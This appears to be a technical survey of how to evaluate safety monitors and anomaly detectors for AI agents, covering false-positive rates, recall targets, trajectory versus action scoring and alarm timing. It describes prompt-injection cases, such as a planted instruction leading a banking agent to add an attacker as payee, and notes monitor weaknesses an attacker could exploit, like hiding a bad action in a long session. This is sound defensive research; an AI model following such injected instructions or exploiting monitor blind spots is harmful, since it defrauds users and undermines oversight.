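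Fixing the FPR is the right choice when the capacity to handle alarms can't grow. That capacity sets the highest acceptable FPR, and the best detector is the one that catches the most anomalies at that rate. The same applies when software blocks flagged actions and users would leave if it blocked them more often. Fixing the FPR can also be the only option when nobody has a representative sample of anomalies. An operator can set a threshold for a 5% FPR using normal traffic alone, but setting one for 95% recall requires knowing how anomalies score.

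Fixing the recall is right when misses are so harmful that the operator has to cap their rate, and the operator can pay for more review. A bank that lets agents make irreversible transfers might decide it can't miss more than 1% of hijacked transfers. If the resulting FPR is too high to handle, the bank can hire reviewers, improve the detector or stop agents from making transfers. If the bank fixed the FPR instead, a weak detector would generate as many false alarms as a strong one and differ only in missing more attacks, which the bank wouldn't see.

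The two conventions can favour different detectors only if the ROC curves cross, as they do for Saito and Rehmsmeier's pair.

Under either convention, the usefulness of the figure depends on which negatives are counted. *Exposure Is Not Commitment* (Sinha, 2026) reports FPR at 90% recall for monitors that decide whether to let an agent's action go ahead. Its main test uses 141 unsafe cases, in which an agent followed an attacker's instructions, 99 in which the agent saw such instructions and ignored them, and 40 with no attack. At a fixed threshold, one monitor raised an early alarm in 136 of the 141 unsafe cases, a recall of 96%. It also did so in 94 of the 99 cases where the agent ignored the attack (an FPR of 95%), but in only one of the 40 clean cases (2.5%). Sinha notes that the harm from false alarms on clean traffic is still unmeasured for the monitors trained to tell unsafe cases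 from resisted attacks.

### Choosing the target

A common objection to FPR@95 is that 95% is arbitrary. Hendrycks and colleagues used 95% for images but 90% for text, and Humblot-Renaux and colleagues found some papers that use 80%. The target can decide which detector looks better. The intrusion detector that Axelsson asked for catches 70% of intrusions at a tiny FPR, but can catch more only by flagging the remaining cases at random:

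| Required recall | FPR of the running example | FPR of Axelsson's detector |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 0.1% | 0.001% |
| 90% | 1% | 67% |

At a required recall of 70%, Axelsson's detector has one hundredth of the running example's false-positive rate, but at 90% it would flag two thirds of all harmless traffic.

The objection is strong against a benchmark that uses 95% recall by habit, but weaker against an operator who has a reason for the target, such as a limit on losses or on how many false alarms are worth accepting to prevent one miss. Suppose the operator in the running example would accept 500 false alarms per miss prevented. Raising recall from 90% to 95% is then worthwhile, because it adds about 300 false alarms for each extra anomaly caught, but going on to 99% isn't, because it adds about 1,900. Users of a benchmark may accept different ratios, so publishing the FPR at several recalls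 avoids favouring one.

AUC-ROC and AUC-PR replace a single arbitrary recall target with an average over all recall targets, but that average still depends on weights that no operator has chosen.

### What a single point leaves out

PromptGuard 1 looks nearly useless at an FPR of 1%, where its recall is 21.2%, but its recall must reach at least about 86% by an FPR of 5%, assuming that its AUC of 0.987 is the area under the ROC curve. The area above the curve is then only 0.013, and the poor recall at FPRs below 1% accounts for at least 0.008 of it. The remaining area is too small for recall at 5% to be any lower. An operator that could tolerate an FPR of 5% might find the model acceptable, but wouldn't learn this from its recall at 1%.

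A single point therefore works best for testing whether a detector meets a known requirement. An operator needs more of the curve to see how the result would change under a different requirement. Reporting FPR at 80%, 90%, 95% and 99% recall would have revealed most of the differences described above.

Partial AUC is another option when the acceptable FPR is known only roughly. Haluška and colleagues compared 16 ways of rebalancing training data with no rebalancing on 23 data sets. They computed partial AUC up to an FPR equal to the ratio of anomalies to negatives, following their rule of thumb. No rebalancing had an average rank of 6.2 by AUC-PR and 6.8 by AUC-ROC, where lower is better, but 10.9 by partial AUC. Randomly discarding negatives improved from about 10 by AUC-PR and AUC-ROC to 5.8 by partial AUC. A group that chose its training method by AUC-PR or AUC-ROC could easily have picked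 one that does worse at the thresholds it would use.

### The influence of the weakest anomalies

FPR@95 depends heavily on a few low-scoring anomalies, because they determine the threshold. With 20 anomalies, the evaluator needs to catch 19, so the second-lowest score sets the threshold and the other 19 scores have no further effect. The running example has a true FPR@95 of 2.5%, but estimates from small test sets would vary widely even with an unlimited supply of negatives:

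| Anomalies in the test set | Range containing 90% of FPR@95 estimates |
|---|---|
| 20 | 0.2% to 6.5% |
| 100 | 1.0% to 4.7% |
| 1,000 | 1.9% to 3.2% |

With 20 anomalies, two research groups could test the same detector and report values that differ by a factor of ten.

Labelling errors distort FPR@95 even more. Suppose that ten of the 100 anomalies in a test set are harmless sessions that an annotator mislabelled. To reach 95% recall, the detector has to flag at least five of them. They score like other harmless sessions, so the threshold falls to around the median negative score, and FPR@95 rises from 2.5% to nearly 50%. At a required recall of 80%, the same errors would raise the false-positive rate much less. An evaluator who gets a surprisingly high FPR@95 should therefore check the labels of the lowest-scoring anomalies before concluding that the detector is at fault.

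If the labels are right, a safety team wants this sensitivity to weak anomalies. An attacker who can choose among methods will prefer those that score low, and an average over all anomalies would hide them. But the required recall doesn't restrict which anomalies make up the missed 5%. They could be random or include every attack of one kind. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues ran ODIN at a single threshold with a 5% FPR, and it missed 4.3% of the anomalies from one image collection but 50.9% of those from another. Many benchmarks instead set a new threshold for each collection. An operator can't do this because attacks don't arrive labelled by type. Reporting recall separately for each important kind of anomaly, all at one threshold, would show such differences.

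### How many cases a claim needs

A measured recall of 100% doesn't prove that the true recall is above 95%, because the test set may have been lucky. A detector with a true recall of exactly 95% catches n anomalies in a row with probability 0.95ⁿ. This drops below 5% when n reaches 59. An evaluator who tests 59 anomalies at a threshold fixed in advance, and sees no misses, can therefore claim a recall of at least 95% with 95% confidence. The same reasoning applies to false alarms:

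| Claim, with 95% confidence | Cases needed with no errors | Cases needed with one error |
|---|---|---|
| Recall of at least 90% | 29 anomalies | 46 anomalies |
| Recall of at least 95% | 59 anomalies | 93 anomalies |
| Recall of at least 99% | 299 anomalies | 473 anomalies |
| FPR below 0.1% | about 3,000 negatives | about 4,700 negatives |

If a detector makes no errors in n cases, its true error rate is below approximately 3/n. Confirming Axelsson's requirement of one false alarm in 100,000 would therefore take about 300,000 negatives. These numbers assume that the cases are independent. Fifty-nine rewordings of the same attack provide much weaker evidence than 59 different attacks.

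A detector can produce no false positives in a test and still have an FPR above zero. *Gandalf the Red* (2025) studied defences that stop a language model from revealing a password. At one level of defence, GPT-4o-mini blocked none of the ordinary harmless prompts, but the 95% confidence interval for the FPR extended up to 0.37%. The study measured much higher FPRs on harmless prompts that the researchers had written to be difficult.

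Anthropic's classifier for Claude Code is one of the few deployed agent monitors with a published FPR on real traffic. Chennabasappa and colleagues' figures for PromptGuard come from a test set, so they don't show how often it raises false alarms in Meta's own traffic. Negatives are usually easier to collect than anomalies, so FPR can usually be estimated more precisely than recall. Anthropic measured an FPR of 0.4% on 10,000 tool calls, which puts the true rate between about 0.3% and 0.5%. It measured recall on only 52 overeager actions. Even if the classifier had caught all of them, Anthropic could not have claimed 95% recall with 95% confidence, because a detector with exactly 95% recall would have a 7% chance of catching all 52.

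When anomalies are scarce, guaranteeing a recall also means accepting a higher FPR. An evaluator can set the threshold at the lowest of 59 anomaly scores and claim 95% recall with 95% confidence, whatever the shape of the score distribution. But this threshold will usually be lower than necessary. In the running example, its FPR would typically be about 9%, compared with 2.5% at the threshold that gives exactly 95% recall. With 299 anomalies, the evaluator can make the same claim using the ninth-lowest score, which lowers the typical FPR to about 4% and results in roughly 5,000 fewer false alarms per 100,000 sessions.

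*Open Category Detection with PAC Guarantees* (2018) reaches a similar conclusion for a harder problem, detecting anomalies from categories absent from the training data. Its method guarantees, with high probability, that a detector catches a chosen share of these anomalies. This takes more data than a guarantee about average accuracy, because the method must estimate the low end of the anomalies' score distribution, where few cases fall. The paper says that when a single miss would be a serious threat, there is little to do except collect more data or accept more false alarms. The guarantee also assumes that anomalies come from a well-defined distribution. Attackers who change their methods to avoid a detector break that assumption, so data on old attacks can't guarantee recall on new ones, however much is collected.

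### What false alarms cost reviewers

Yan, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Positive-Unlabeled Learning for Agent Safety False Alarm Auditing*, studied alarms from three safety monitors for AI agents, in four combinations of monitor and benchmark. In each combination, between 39.4% and 57.9% of the alarms were false. They call this share a high false-positive rate, but it is 1 − precision, and it would be higher for an operator whose agents misbehave less often than those in the benchmarks.

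The 510 alarms in the main experiment include 239 false ones. Yan and colleagues found that true and false alarms had thoroughly mixed scores, so a reviewer who starts with the least suspicious alarms finds about as many false ones as a reviewer who chooses at random. For these monitors, raising the threshold would discard true alarms almost as fast as false ones, so accepting a lower recall would hardly improve precision.

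The researchers trained a separate model to rank the alarms from most to least likely to be false. They trained it on a small set of agent runs that people had verified as safe, and on unlabelled alarms. The table shows how many of the top-ranked alarms were false. The model's results are averages over three training runs, and the figures for random choice are calculated from the overall share of false alarms.

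| Alarms reviewed | Random choice | Monitor's own score | Yan and colleagues' model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 27 (5%) | 13 | 12 | 23 |
| 52 (10%) | 24 | 24 | 37 |
| 104 (20%) | 49 | 50 | 65 |

On a larger benchmark with 4,054 alarms, the model found 94 false alarms in the top 5%, compared with 71 for an ensemble built from the strongest earlier method.

The model finds false alarms faster, but after reviewers have checked the top 104 alarms, about 43% of the remaining 406 are still false, compared with 47% at the start. The main experiments count alarms rather than hours, so they don't show how much time a team would save. They also don't test whether reviewers become more careful when they see fewer false alarms, though the paper cites earlier research in which repeated false warnings reduced people's trust.

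Yan and colleagues intend the ranking only to set the order of review and advise against using it to dismiss alarms automatically. Dismissing the top 104 alarms unread would remove 65 false alarms, but also 39 of the 271 true ones. If the monitor and filter together had to catch 95% of unsafe runs, they would fall well short, because even if the monitor caught every unsafe run, only 86% would remain after this step.

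## Scoring whole trajectories and scoring single actions

A trajectory is the full record of an agent's work on a task, such as one session in the running example. An action is one step in it, such as a tool call. An evaluator can count either as a case, and the choice can greatly change a detector's precision, false-positive rate and AUC-PR.

### What changes with the unit

Suppose each of the operator's 100,000 sessions contains 50 actions, and each of the 100 anomalous sessions contains one bad action. Prevalence is 0.1% by session but 0.002% by action, because the same 100 anomalies are now spread among five million cases. The chance level of AUC-PR, which is about equal to prevalence, also falls fiftyfold. A detector with the running example's score curves would get these figures in each case:

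| Unit counted | Cases | Anomalies | False alarms at 90% recall | Precision | AUC-PR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Session | 100,000 | 100 | about 1,000 | 8.3% | 0.64 |
| Action | 5,000,000 | 100 | about 50,000 | 0.18% | 0.23 |

AUC-ROC is 0.995 in both rows.

Recall can also depend on the unit being scored. Suppose attackers hijack ten sessions, one with 41 bad actions and the other nine with one each. A detector that catches all 41 but misses the other nine has a recall of 82% by action but only 10% by session.

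Action-level figures also need action-level labels. An evaluator who knows only which sessions attackers hijacked might label every action in them as an anomaly. A detector that flagged only the one bad action in each 50-action session would then have a recall of 2%.

### The maximum and its false alarms

Many detectors score individual actions, but an operator may need one score for the whole trajectory. A simple rule is to use the highest action score, so that the detector flags a trajectory if any of its actions reaches the threshold. Pramod and colleagues in effect use this rule, since their monitors block a conversation at the first message whose suspicion rating reaches the threshold.

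Under this rule, every action in a harmless trajectory is another chance of a false alarm. If each of n harmless actions has a false-positive rate of f and the errors are independent, then

trajectory FPR = 1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

| Action FPR | 10 actions | 50 actions | 200 actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02% | 0.2% | 1.0% | 3.9% |
| 0.1% | 1.0% | 4.9% | 18.1% |
| 1% | 9.6% | 39.5% | 86.6% |

An action FPR of 1% would flag 39.5% of harmless sessions with 50 actions. To flag only 1% of those sessions, the detector needs an action FPR of about 0.02%, or one false alarm in 5,000 actions. In the running example, this means raising the threshold from 2.33 to 3.54, which lowers recall on single bad actions from 90% to 53%.

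Errors within a session are rarely independent. A backup job might make 20 similar calls that all look suspicious, so its false alarms come in a cluster. For harmless trajectories of equal length, the following holds however the errors are related:

trajectory FPR = n × f / average number of false alarms per flagged trajectory

With 50 actions and an action FPR of 1%, a harmless trajectory has half a false alarm on average. If each flagged trajectory has ten false alarms, only 5% of harmless trajectories are flagged. If all 50 actions always raise false alarms together, only 1% are. Assuming that actions are independent can therefore greatly overestimate the trajectory FPR, so measuring it directly on complete harmless trajectories is safer.

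Long trajectories produce a disproportionate share of false alarms. Suppose 90% of harmless trajectories have ten actions and the rest have 200. At an action FPR of 0.1%, with independent errors, about two thirds of the falsely flagged trajectories would be long. An operator could set a higher threshold for long trajectories, but an attacker could then hide a bad action in one.

Length can also make a useless detector look good. If a detector scores actions at random and each trajectory's score is its highest action score, a 100-action trajectory has a 100/150 chance of outscoring a 50-action one. The detector would therefore have an AUC-ROC of about 0.67 on a test set where every hijacked trajectory is twice as long as every harmless one.

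Scoring a trajectory by its highest action score can also raise recall when an anomalous trajectory contains several bad actions. If there are three and the detector has a 60% chance of catching each, it has a 1 − 0.4³, or 94%, chance of catching at least one, assuming independent errors. If it either catches all three or misses all three, for example because they share an attack technique that may be absent from its training data, recall stays at 60%.

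### Averages, counts and models that read the whole record

Averaging the action scores reduces the influence of a single false alarm, but also that of a single bad action. In a 50-action session, a bad action that scores 3.61 standard deviations above normal raises the average by only 0.07. The average of 50 independent harmless scores has a standard deviation of 0.14, so this increase is hard to distinguish from ordinary variation.

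The average works much better when the anomaly is spread thinly over the trajectory. An agent might copy a database a few records at a time, with no call that looks very suspicious. The table compares the two rules on 50-action sessions with normally distributed, independent scores:

| Kind of anomaly | AUC-ROC with the maximum | AUC-ROC with the average |
|---|---|---|
| One action scores 3.61 standard deviations higher | 0.92 | 0.64 |
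| Every action scores 0.5 standard deviations higher | 0.79 | 0.99 |

Even with the better rule, the AUC-ROC for a single bad action is 0.92 when scoring whole sessions, compared with 0.995 when scoring individual actions. A bad action usually scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, but it less often scores higher than all of 50 harmless ones.

*Trajectory Guard* (Advani, 2026) found that averaging worked poorly. The paper averages embeddings (lists of numbers that represent the meaning of each step) rather than scores, but this dilutes a bad step in the same way. To create anomalies, Advani had a language model insert one to three invalid steps into normal agent plans, such as searching for new apps in the middle of a request about phone contracts. Three standard anomaly detectors applied to the averaged embeddings reached F₁ scores between 0.53 and 0.69. Flagging every plan would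 give an F₁ of about 0.63, because anomalies made up about 46% of the test set.

Trajectory Guard, a small neural network that reads the steps in order, reached 0.92. It checks whether the plan fits the user's task and whether its steps form a normal sequence. On validation data, the F₁ score was 0.82 with only the first check and 0.75 with only the second, so the improvement over the averaged embeddings doesn't come only from reading the steps in order. The inserted steps also made each anomalous plan longer than the original, which may have helped the detector.

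Trajectory Guard also has difficulty with long records. It compresses the whole plan into 128 numbers, and its F₁ score falls from 0.96 for plans of two to five steps to 0.87 for those with 11 or more. Advani reports a recall of 86% on 3,802 anomalous trajectories from a security benchmark. That collection contained no normal trajectories, so the FPR can't be measured on the same data.

Another rule is to count the actions that raise an alarm and flag the trajectory only if there are enough of them. The table assumes 50 independent actions, an action FPR of 1% and a recall of 60% on each bad action:

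| Alarms required | Harmless sessions flagged | Sessions with three bad actions flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 39.5% | 96% |
| 2 | 8.9% | 76% |
| 3 | 1.4% | 40% |

The first figure in the last column is slightly above 94% because a false alarm on another action also flags the session. Requiring three alarms sharply reduces the number of harmless sessions flagged, but raising the threshold could do the same. If the scores follow normal curves of equal width, requiring only one alarm at a higher threshold would flag 48% of anomalous sessions and the same 1.4% of harmless ones. Counting alarms is more useful for anomalies with many bad actions, and it works badly if false alarms cluster, as they do in the backup job.

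None of these rules helps if each action looks normal alone. *TraceAegis* (Liu, Ruan and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent that directs patients to hospital departments and should read the symptoms before choosing one. Choosing a department first is abnormal because of the order, and sending a patient with foot pain to the ear, nose and throat department is abnormal because the calls don't fit together. TraceAegis learns the usual order and meaning of tool calls from normal records and checks new records against both. Its F₁ scores were 0.93 on a test set for a healthcare agent and 0.96 on one for a corporate procurement agent. Nearly a fifth of the traces in each set were anomalies.

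### Alarms that come too late

Trajectory-level scoring counts an alarm as a hit wherever it occurs in a harmful trajectory. If an agent emails a password to an attacker at step 20 and the detector reacts at step 21, the trajectory still counts as detected, although the attacker already has the password. To prevent harm, an operator needs to know how the detector performs on the record available before the harmful action runs.

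Sinha measured this difference in three-step trajectories, where any unsafe tool call came at the third step. One monitor uses a second language model to describe the agent's internal activity in words, and a simple classifier then scores these descriptions. The monitor had to distinguish cases in which the agent followed an attacker's instructions from cases in which it resisted them. Its AUC-ROC was 0.934 with all three steps but 0.556 with only the first two, and the 95% interval for the lower figure (0.483 to 0.629) included 0.5, the chance level. Nearly all the monitor's apparent ability to predict unsafe behaviour therefore came from the step at which the behaviour occurred.

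Once the agent has proposed a tool call, a much simpler detector is enough. A rule that checks the call against a list of unsafe tools made no errors, though this was almost guaranteed because the study defines unsafe cases by the tool called. The rule gives no advance warning, but it can still prevent harm if the software holds each call until the check is finished.

Sinha defines lead time as the number of steps between a monitor's first alarm and the unsafe action. An alarm at the unsafe step has a lead time of zero, and the maximum in these three-step trajectories is two. Lead time can be misleading without a false-positive rate. Sinha's trained monitors gave early alarms almost as often when the agent resisted an attack as when it followed one, because they had learned to detect an attack rather than predict whether the agent would follow it.

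Early prediction became possible when Sinha retrained the monitors to separate attacks the agent followed from those it resisted, using only the first two steps. A logistic regression on the agent's internal activity reached an AUC-ROC of 0.853, and a classifier using the visible text reached 0.855. On user tasks absent from the training data, these figures fell to about 0.80 and 0.78. The monitor based on written descriptions stayed near chance, at 0.570. An evaluation that allowed all three steps would have favoured that monitor even though it could not give early warning.

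### Alarms that come too early

Pramod and colleagues penalise alarms that come too early as well as too late. They define a harm window that opens when the agent first commits to something harmful and closes when it carries out the attacker's goal. In one of their traces, the agent commits to sending a phishing email at message 25 and sends the stolen passwords to the attacker at message 68. A first alarm at either of these messages is timely, but one at message 1 is too early and one at message 71 is too late. Recall is then the sum of three shares:

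recall = early + timely + late

The table shows results for attacks in which a user splits a harmful goal into requests that look innocent separately. The FPR is at most 10%, counted over whole harmless conversations:

| What the monitor does | AUC-ROC | Recall | Timely share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rates the agent's current message alone | 0.904 | 78% | 33% |
| Reads the conversation and rates its overall intent | 0.960 | 96% | 17% |
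| Reads the conversation and rates the agent's latest action | 0.952 | 94% | 43% |
| Rates passages that another model quotes from the conversation | 0.953 | 93% | 50% |

The monitor with the highest AUC-ROC and recall has the lowest timely share. The researchers attribute almost all of the gap between recall and timely share to early alarms. The gap only approximates the number of badly timed alarms, because they chose the best threshold for each column separately. Choosing the threshold on separate data lowered the timely shares by about 12 percentage points on average.

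The start of the harm window is also uncertain. Language models chose it, and when two of them labelled the same 40 traces, they picked the same message in 67.5%. Also counting alarms up to four messages before the window as timely raised the timely share by 14 to 27 percentage points for the five monitors compared, but didn't change their order, so the ranking is more reliable than the shares.

Treating an early alarm as a failure is debatable. Blocking the conversation at that point would still prevent the attack, but a reviewer who opens the record may find nothing wrong yet and let the agent continue. Pramod and colleagues inspected 21 early alarms and found that they often flagged preparatory steps that did no direct harm.

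The researchers also copied the harmful conversations and changed each copy so that the agent refuses at the point where it first did something harmful. With most of the language models tested, the monitors that rate actions still flagged 28% to 48% of these copies. An operator who wants to stop only harmful actions would count these as false alarms, but they might be useful for finding malicious users.

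Timing was much less of a problem for attacks hidden in tool results. The third monitor in the table detected 99.7% of them, with a timely share of 95%. The typical window was only two messages long, but an agent that follows an injected instruction does so abruptly, without the long preparation of the split requests.

### Credit for a whole anomalous stretch

Researchers who study time series, such as sensor readings from a water-treatment plant, have had similar problems choosing which unit to score. An anomaly in this data often lasts for hundreds of readings, but a single alarm may be enough to alert an engineer. Many papers therefore use point adjustment, which counts every reading in an anomalous stretch as detected if the detector flags any one of them. In an example from *Unsupervised Anomaly Detection in Time-series* (2022), this raises recall from 20% to 79%, precision from 75%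 to 92% and the F₁ score from 0.32 to 0.85, even though the alarms are the same.

*Towards a Rigorous Evaluation of Time-Series Anomaly Detection* (Kim, Choi and colleagues) showed that random scores can do extremely well after point adjustment. Suppose 5% of all readings are anomalous and form one stretch of 1,000 readings, and a detector flags 0.5% of readings at random. The chance that it flags at least one reading in the stretch is 1 − 0.995¹⁰⁰⁰, or 99.3%. If it does, point adjustment counts all 1,000 readings as detected, and the detector's F₁ score is about 0.95, compared with about 0.01 without adjustment.

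Point adjustment fails because it counts hits by whole anomalous stretches but false alarms by single readings. One chance alarm in a stretch of 1,000 readings counts as 1,000 hits, while a false alarm counts as one false positive. An evaluator of agent monitors would make the same mistake by combining recall per trajectory with FPR per action. In the earlier example with three bad actions, the evaluator could report 94% recall at a 1% FPR, although the detector would flag 39.5% of harmless trajectories. If both rates are computed per trajectory, taking the maximum action score gives a random detector no advantage, because it flags harmless trajectories as often as anomalous ones of the same length.

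Kim and colleagues also compared published results with and without adjustment. On data from one water-treatment testbed, the correlation between the two F₁ scores was −0.59, so a higher adjusted score did not indicate a higher unadjusted one. But they warn that the unadjusted score can underrate a detector, because some readings within a labelled stretch look normal and a detector shouldn't lose credit for not flagging them. They suggest adjusting only when the detector has flagged more than a chosen percentage of the stretch.

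Point adjustment also ignores timing. In examples from *Formally Exploring Time-Series Anomaly Detection Evaluation Metrics* (2025), a detector that flags the beginning of a stretch and one that flags only a later part both have an adjusted recall of 100%. *Navigating the Metric Maze* (2023), a survey of such metrics, describes two variants that reward early detection. One gives credit only if an alarm comes within the first k readings of the anomaly, and the other counts only the readings after the first correct alarm as detected.

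Tatbul, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *Precision and Recall for Time Series*, proposed a more flexible solution. They calculate recall separately for each anomalous stretch and then average over stretches, so a long anomaly doesn't count more than a short one. For each stretch,

recall = α × existence + (1 − α) × overlap

Existence is 1 if the detector flags any part of the stretch and 0 otherwise. Overlap is the share of the stretch that the detector flags. The evaluator can weight some positions more heavily and give less credit for fragmented alarms. Precision uses the same overlap calculation for each stretch that the detector flags, but has no existence reward.

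Suppose an agent takes five harmful actions in a row, and the evaluator weights them 5, 4, 3, 2 and 1 to favour early detection. An alarm on only the first action has an overlap of 5/15, and an alarm on only the last has an overlap of 1/15. With α at 0.5, recall is 0.67 for the early alarm and 0.53 for the late one. This small difference suits a process that does more damage the longer it runs, but not a single irreversible transfer, where an alarm after the money has moved should score zero. A strict limit, like the end of Pramod and colleagues' window, is more appropriate for this kind of harm.

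Lyu (2026), in *Did We Actually Fix It?*, tested metrics that researchers now use instead of point adjustment. The main data are 250 time series, each with one anomalous stretch that typically lasts about 100 readings. For each series, Lyu checked whether a detector with no skill could reach at least 90% of the score of the best of six real detectors:

| Metric | Series where one random attempt succeeds | Series where the best of 41 succeeds |
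|---|---|---|
| AUC-ROC | 4% | 60% |
| AUC-PR | 2% | 8% |
| Range-based F₁ | 1% | 6% |

A random detector is unlikely to score well on any of the three metrics in a single attempt, but reporting only the best of many attempts can easily inflate its AUC-ROC. Lyu explains that the hundred anomalous readings in a series behave almost like one case, so a random detector's AUC-ROC varies widely. Its AUC-PR stays close to the prevalence of anomalies, which is very low, so luck inflates it less. Evaluators of agent monitors have the same shortage of independent cases. A thousand bad actions from 20 hijacked sessions may provide little more evidence than 20 anomalies, and a confidence interval that treats them as 1,000 independent cases would be far too narrow.

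### Reviewing, blocking and locating faults

Someone who reviews finished sessions should use trajectory-level metrics. The reviewer opens a session once no matter how many of its actions raised alarms, so the trajectory FPR determines the workload. An alarm on the last step is as useful as one on the first, because the review happens after the agent has finished.

Blocking actions before they run requires action-level scores that use only the record up to that point. The action FPR is then the share of harmless actions that the detector blocks. Anthropic's classifier for Claude Code wrongly blocks 0.4% of harmless actions, so a session with 50 harmless actions would average 0.2 wrong blocks. If the errors were independent, about 18% of such sessions would have at least one wrong block. The average matters more if a blocked agent tries another approach, and the share of sessions matters more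 if a block ends the session. For recall, an attack should count as stopped only if the detector flags the action that would do the damage or an earlier one.

A detector that is good at scoring whole trajectories may be poor at locating the fault within one. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *TrajAD*, studied fault location so that an agent could retry from the step before its first error instead of restarting the task. They introduced errors at chosen steps in correct trajectories and had a language model continue from there. The errors included wrong tool calls, pointless loops and failures to stop when a task was finished or impossible. The data set has 63,484 trajectories, half of them anomalous.

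The researchers trained a small language model, also called TrajAD, to classify trajectories as normal or anomalous and to identify the first faulty step. Its F₁ score, averaged over the two classes, was 81.8%, but it located the faulty step in only 53.75% of cases. Four general-purpose models without this training had F₁ scores between 31% and 70%, and none located more than 10% of the faults.

How the researchers scored error location made a large difference. In early experiments, models named the right step number about 71.5% of the time, but often didn't identify what was wrong with that step. The researchers had placed most errors away from the start of the trajectories, which may have made guessing easier. Their final metric also requires the model's description of the error to resemble the correct one, although the similarity threshold is low.

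Fault location was also harder to transfer to a new kind of task. On simulated household and other physical tasks, a version of TrajAD trained without any such examples had an F₁ score of 83.1% for its trajectory-level verdicts, almost the same as the 83.8% of a version trained with them. But the first version located only 38% of the faults, while the second located 53%.

Some uses don't require finding the exact step. If TrajAD picks a step slightly too early, the agent repeats some correct work but still removes the error, provided it can undo its actions. If TrajAD picks a step too late, the error stays in the record and the agent builds on it again. For this use, an evaluator should report early and late misses separately, along with how many steps the agent would have to repeat after each.

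## How the test set changes the figures

Even after an evaluator has decided what counts as a case, the figures depend on which cases go into the test set. The share of anomalies affects precision, and the kind of negatives affects the false-positive rate. A test set from the same source as the training data can also make a detector look far better than it will be in use. Abbasi and colleagues measured these effects on detectors of hijacked AI agents.

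In the audit mentioned earlier, attacks or anomalies made up 16% to 86% of the mixed test sets, and none of the eleven evaluations varied that share. Only four reported a threshold-free measure, such as AUC-ROC or AUC-PR. The others gave results at one threshold or no figures. Six did not test on data from a second source, and only one considered attackers who adapt to the detector. The researchers found these evaluations through targeted searches rather than a systematic review, so they may have missed better ones.

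If its recall and FPR stayed the same, the researchers' own logistic regression would have a precision of 44% on a test set with 16.5% attacks, the lowest share in the audit, and 96% on one with 86.3% attacks, the highest share.

### Two benchmarks and a fixed threshold

Most of the study uses AgentDrift, a collection of 12,536 synthetic agent sessions that Pinjari and Saint-Germain describe in *AgentDrift* (2026). Llama 3.3, a language model from Meta, wrote all of them. The sessions cover email, banking, web browsing, coding and medical work, and fall into four categories:

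- 4,000 benign sessions
- 5,536 attacked sessions, in which the agent reads a planted instruction and acts on it
- 1,500 failed attacks, in which the agent reads the instruction and refuses
- 1,500 hard negatives, which are harmless but look suspicious

In one attacked session, a bank customer asks about loan fees. The fee lookup returns a fake policy containing an instruction to send sensitive information to an outside address for "review", and the agent adds that address as a payee. In one hard negative, a user asks the agent to summarize an email thread and send the summary to colleagues. One email in the thread contains a request to forward a document to an audit address, and the summary mentions a $5,000 transfer. The session is harmless because the audit address belongs to the user's own company and the agent sends the summary only to colleagues.

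The second benchmark, AgentDojo, contains recorded runs of real language models doing office, travel, banking and messaging tasks while attackers plant instructions in the tool results. Abbasi and colleagues used runs of five models, with 2,294 compromised and 392 benign records.

One study trained several detectors on AgentDrift and set each threshold to catch 80% of the attacked sessions in the training data. It left the thresholds unchanged for the test data, which contained 831 attacked sessions, 600 benign ones and 225 hard negatives. It then held each detector's measured recall and FPR fixed and calculated its precision for attack rates from 1% to 10%. Each detector scored a session once, after the session had finished, so recall here is the share of hijackings found afterwards rather than prevented.

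### Precision when attacks are rare

The table shows results for three detectors at a 2% attack rate. The two logistic regressions use features of the agent's behaviour, and one also uses the number of calls to each tool. The sequence model is the recurrent neural network described earlier.

| Detector | AUC-ROC | Prevalence-weighted average precision | Recall | FPR | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
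| Logistic regression, behaviour only | 0.830 | 0.152 | 79.5% | 28.4% | 5.4% |
| Logistic regression, behaviour and tools | 0.879 | 0.232 | 77.1% | 19.2% | 7.6% |
| Sequence model | 0.936 | 0.382 | 68.2% | 4.5% | 23.8% |

Despite a seemingly good AUC-ROC of 0.879, the second detector would raise about 203 alarms per 1,000 sessions, of which only 15 would be true. At a 0.1% attack rate, its precision would be 0.4%.

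Its prevalence-weighted average precision is 0.232, about three times its precision at the chosen threshold, because the average also includes stricter thresholds.

The sequence model would raise only 58 alarms per 1,000 sessions, about 14 of them true. But it catches 68.2% of attacks instead of the intended 80%, which partly explains its higher precision. Its results fit two normal curves of equal width, with centres about 2.17 standard deviations apart. If those curves hold, lowering the threshold to catch 80% of attacks would double its FPR to about 9% and reduce its precision to about 15%, still about twice that of the logistic regression.

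*PIDS-Bench* (2026) reports a similar calculation for detectors of injected instructions in text. Its best fine-tuned model has a precision of 89.3% when one text in ten is an injection, 43.1% at one in 100 and 7.0% at one in 1,000. These figures imply that an injection is about 75 times as likely as a harmless text to raise an alarm. For the logistic regression above, the ratio is only four, which is why its precision is already low at a 2% attack rate.

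### Reweighting instead of discarding attacks

An evaluator can imitate rare attacks by discarding most of those in the test set. To reach a 2% attack rate with 825 negatives, Abbasi and colleagues would have had to keep only about 17 of their 831 attacks. An earlier version of their study did discard attacks this way, and its confidence interval for the logistic regression's average precision was 2.46 times as wide as the interval with reweighting. The reweighted interval runs from 0.183 to 0.330, a width of about 0.15. Discarding attacks instead would give a width of about 0.36, which is too wide to compare most of the detectors.

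Reweighting keeps every attack and counts each false alarm about 49 times, so the recall estimate uses 831 attacks instead of 17. A sample of 17 would include only about three delayed attacks, in which the agent continues its task before acting on the planted instruction, so the detector's measured performance on them would depend largely on chance.

Reweighting can't make up for a shortage of negatives. Abbasi and colleagues also tested a classifier that reads the words in every step. At its training threshold, it raised no false alarms on the 825 negatives, but its precision could still be anywhere from 77% to 100% at a 2% attack rate, and from about 15% to 100% at 0.1%. The researchers therefore limited their range to attack rates of 1% and above.

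### Which negatives and which attacks

The mix of negatives affected precision about as much as a large change in the attack rate. The logistic regression flagged 38.7% of the hard negatives and 11.8% of the benign sessions. Hard negatives were 27% of the test set's negatives but caused about 55% of the false alarms.

| Negatives counted | FPR | Precision at a 2% attack rate |
|---|---|---|
| Benign sessions only | 11.8% | 11.7% |
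| The test set's mix | 19.2% | 7.6% |
| Hard negatives only | 38.7% | 3.9% |

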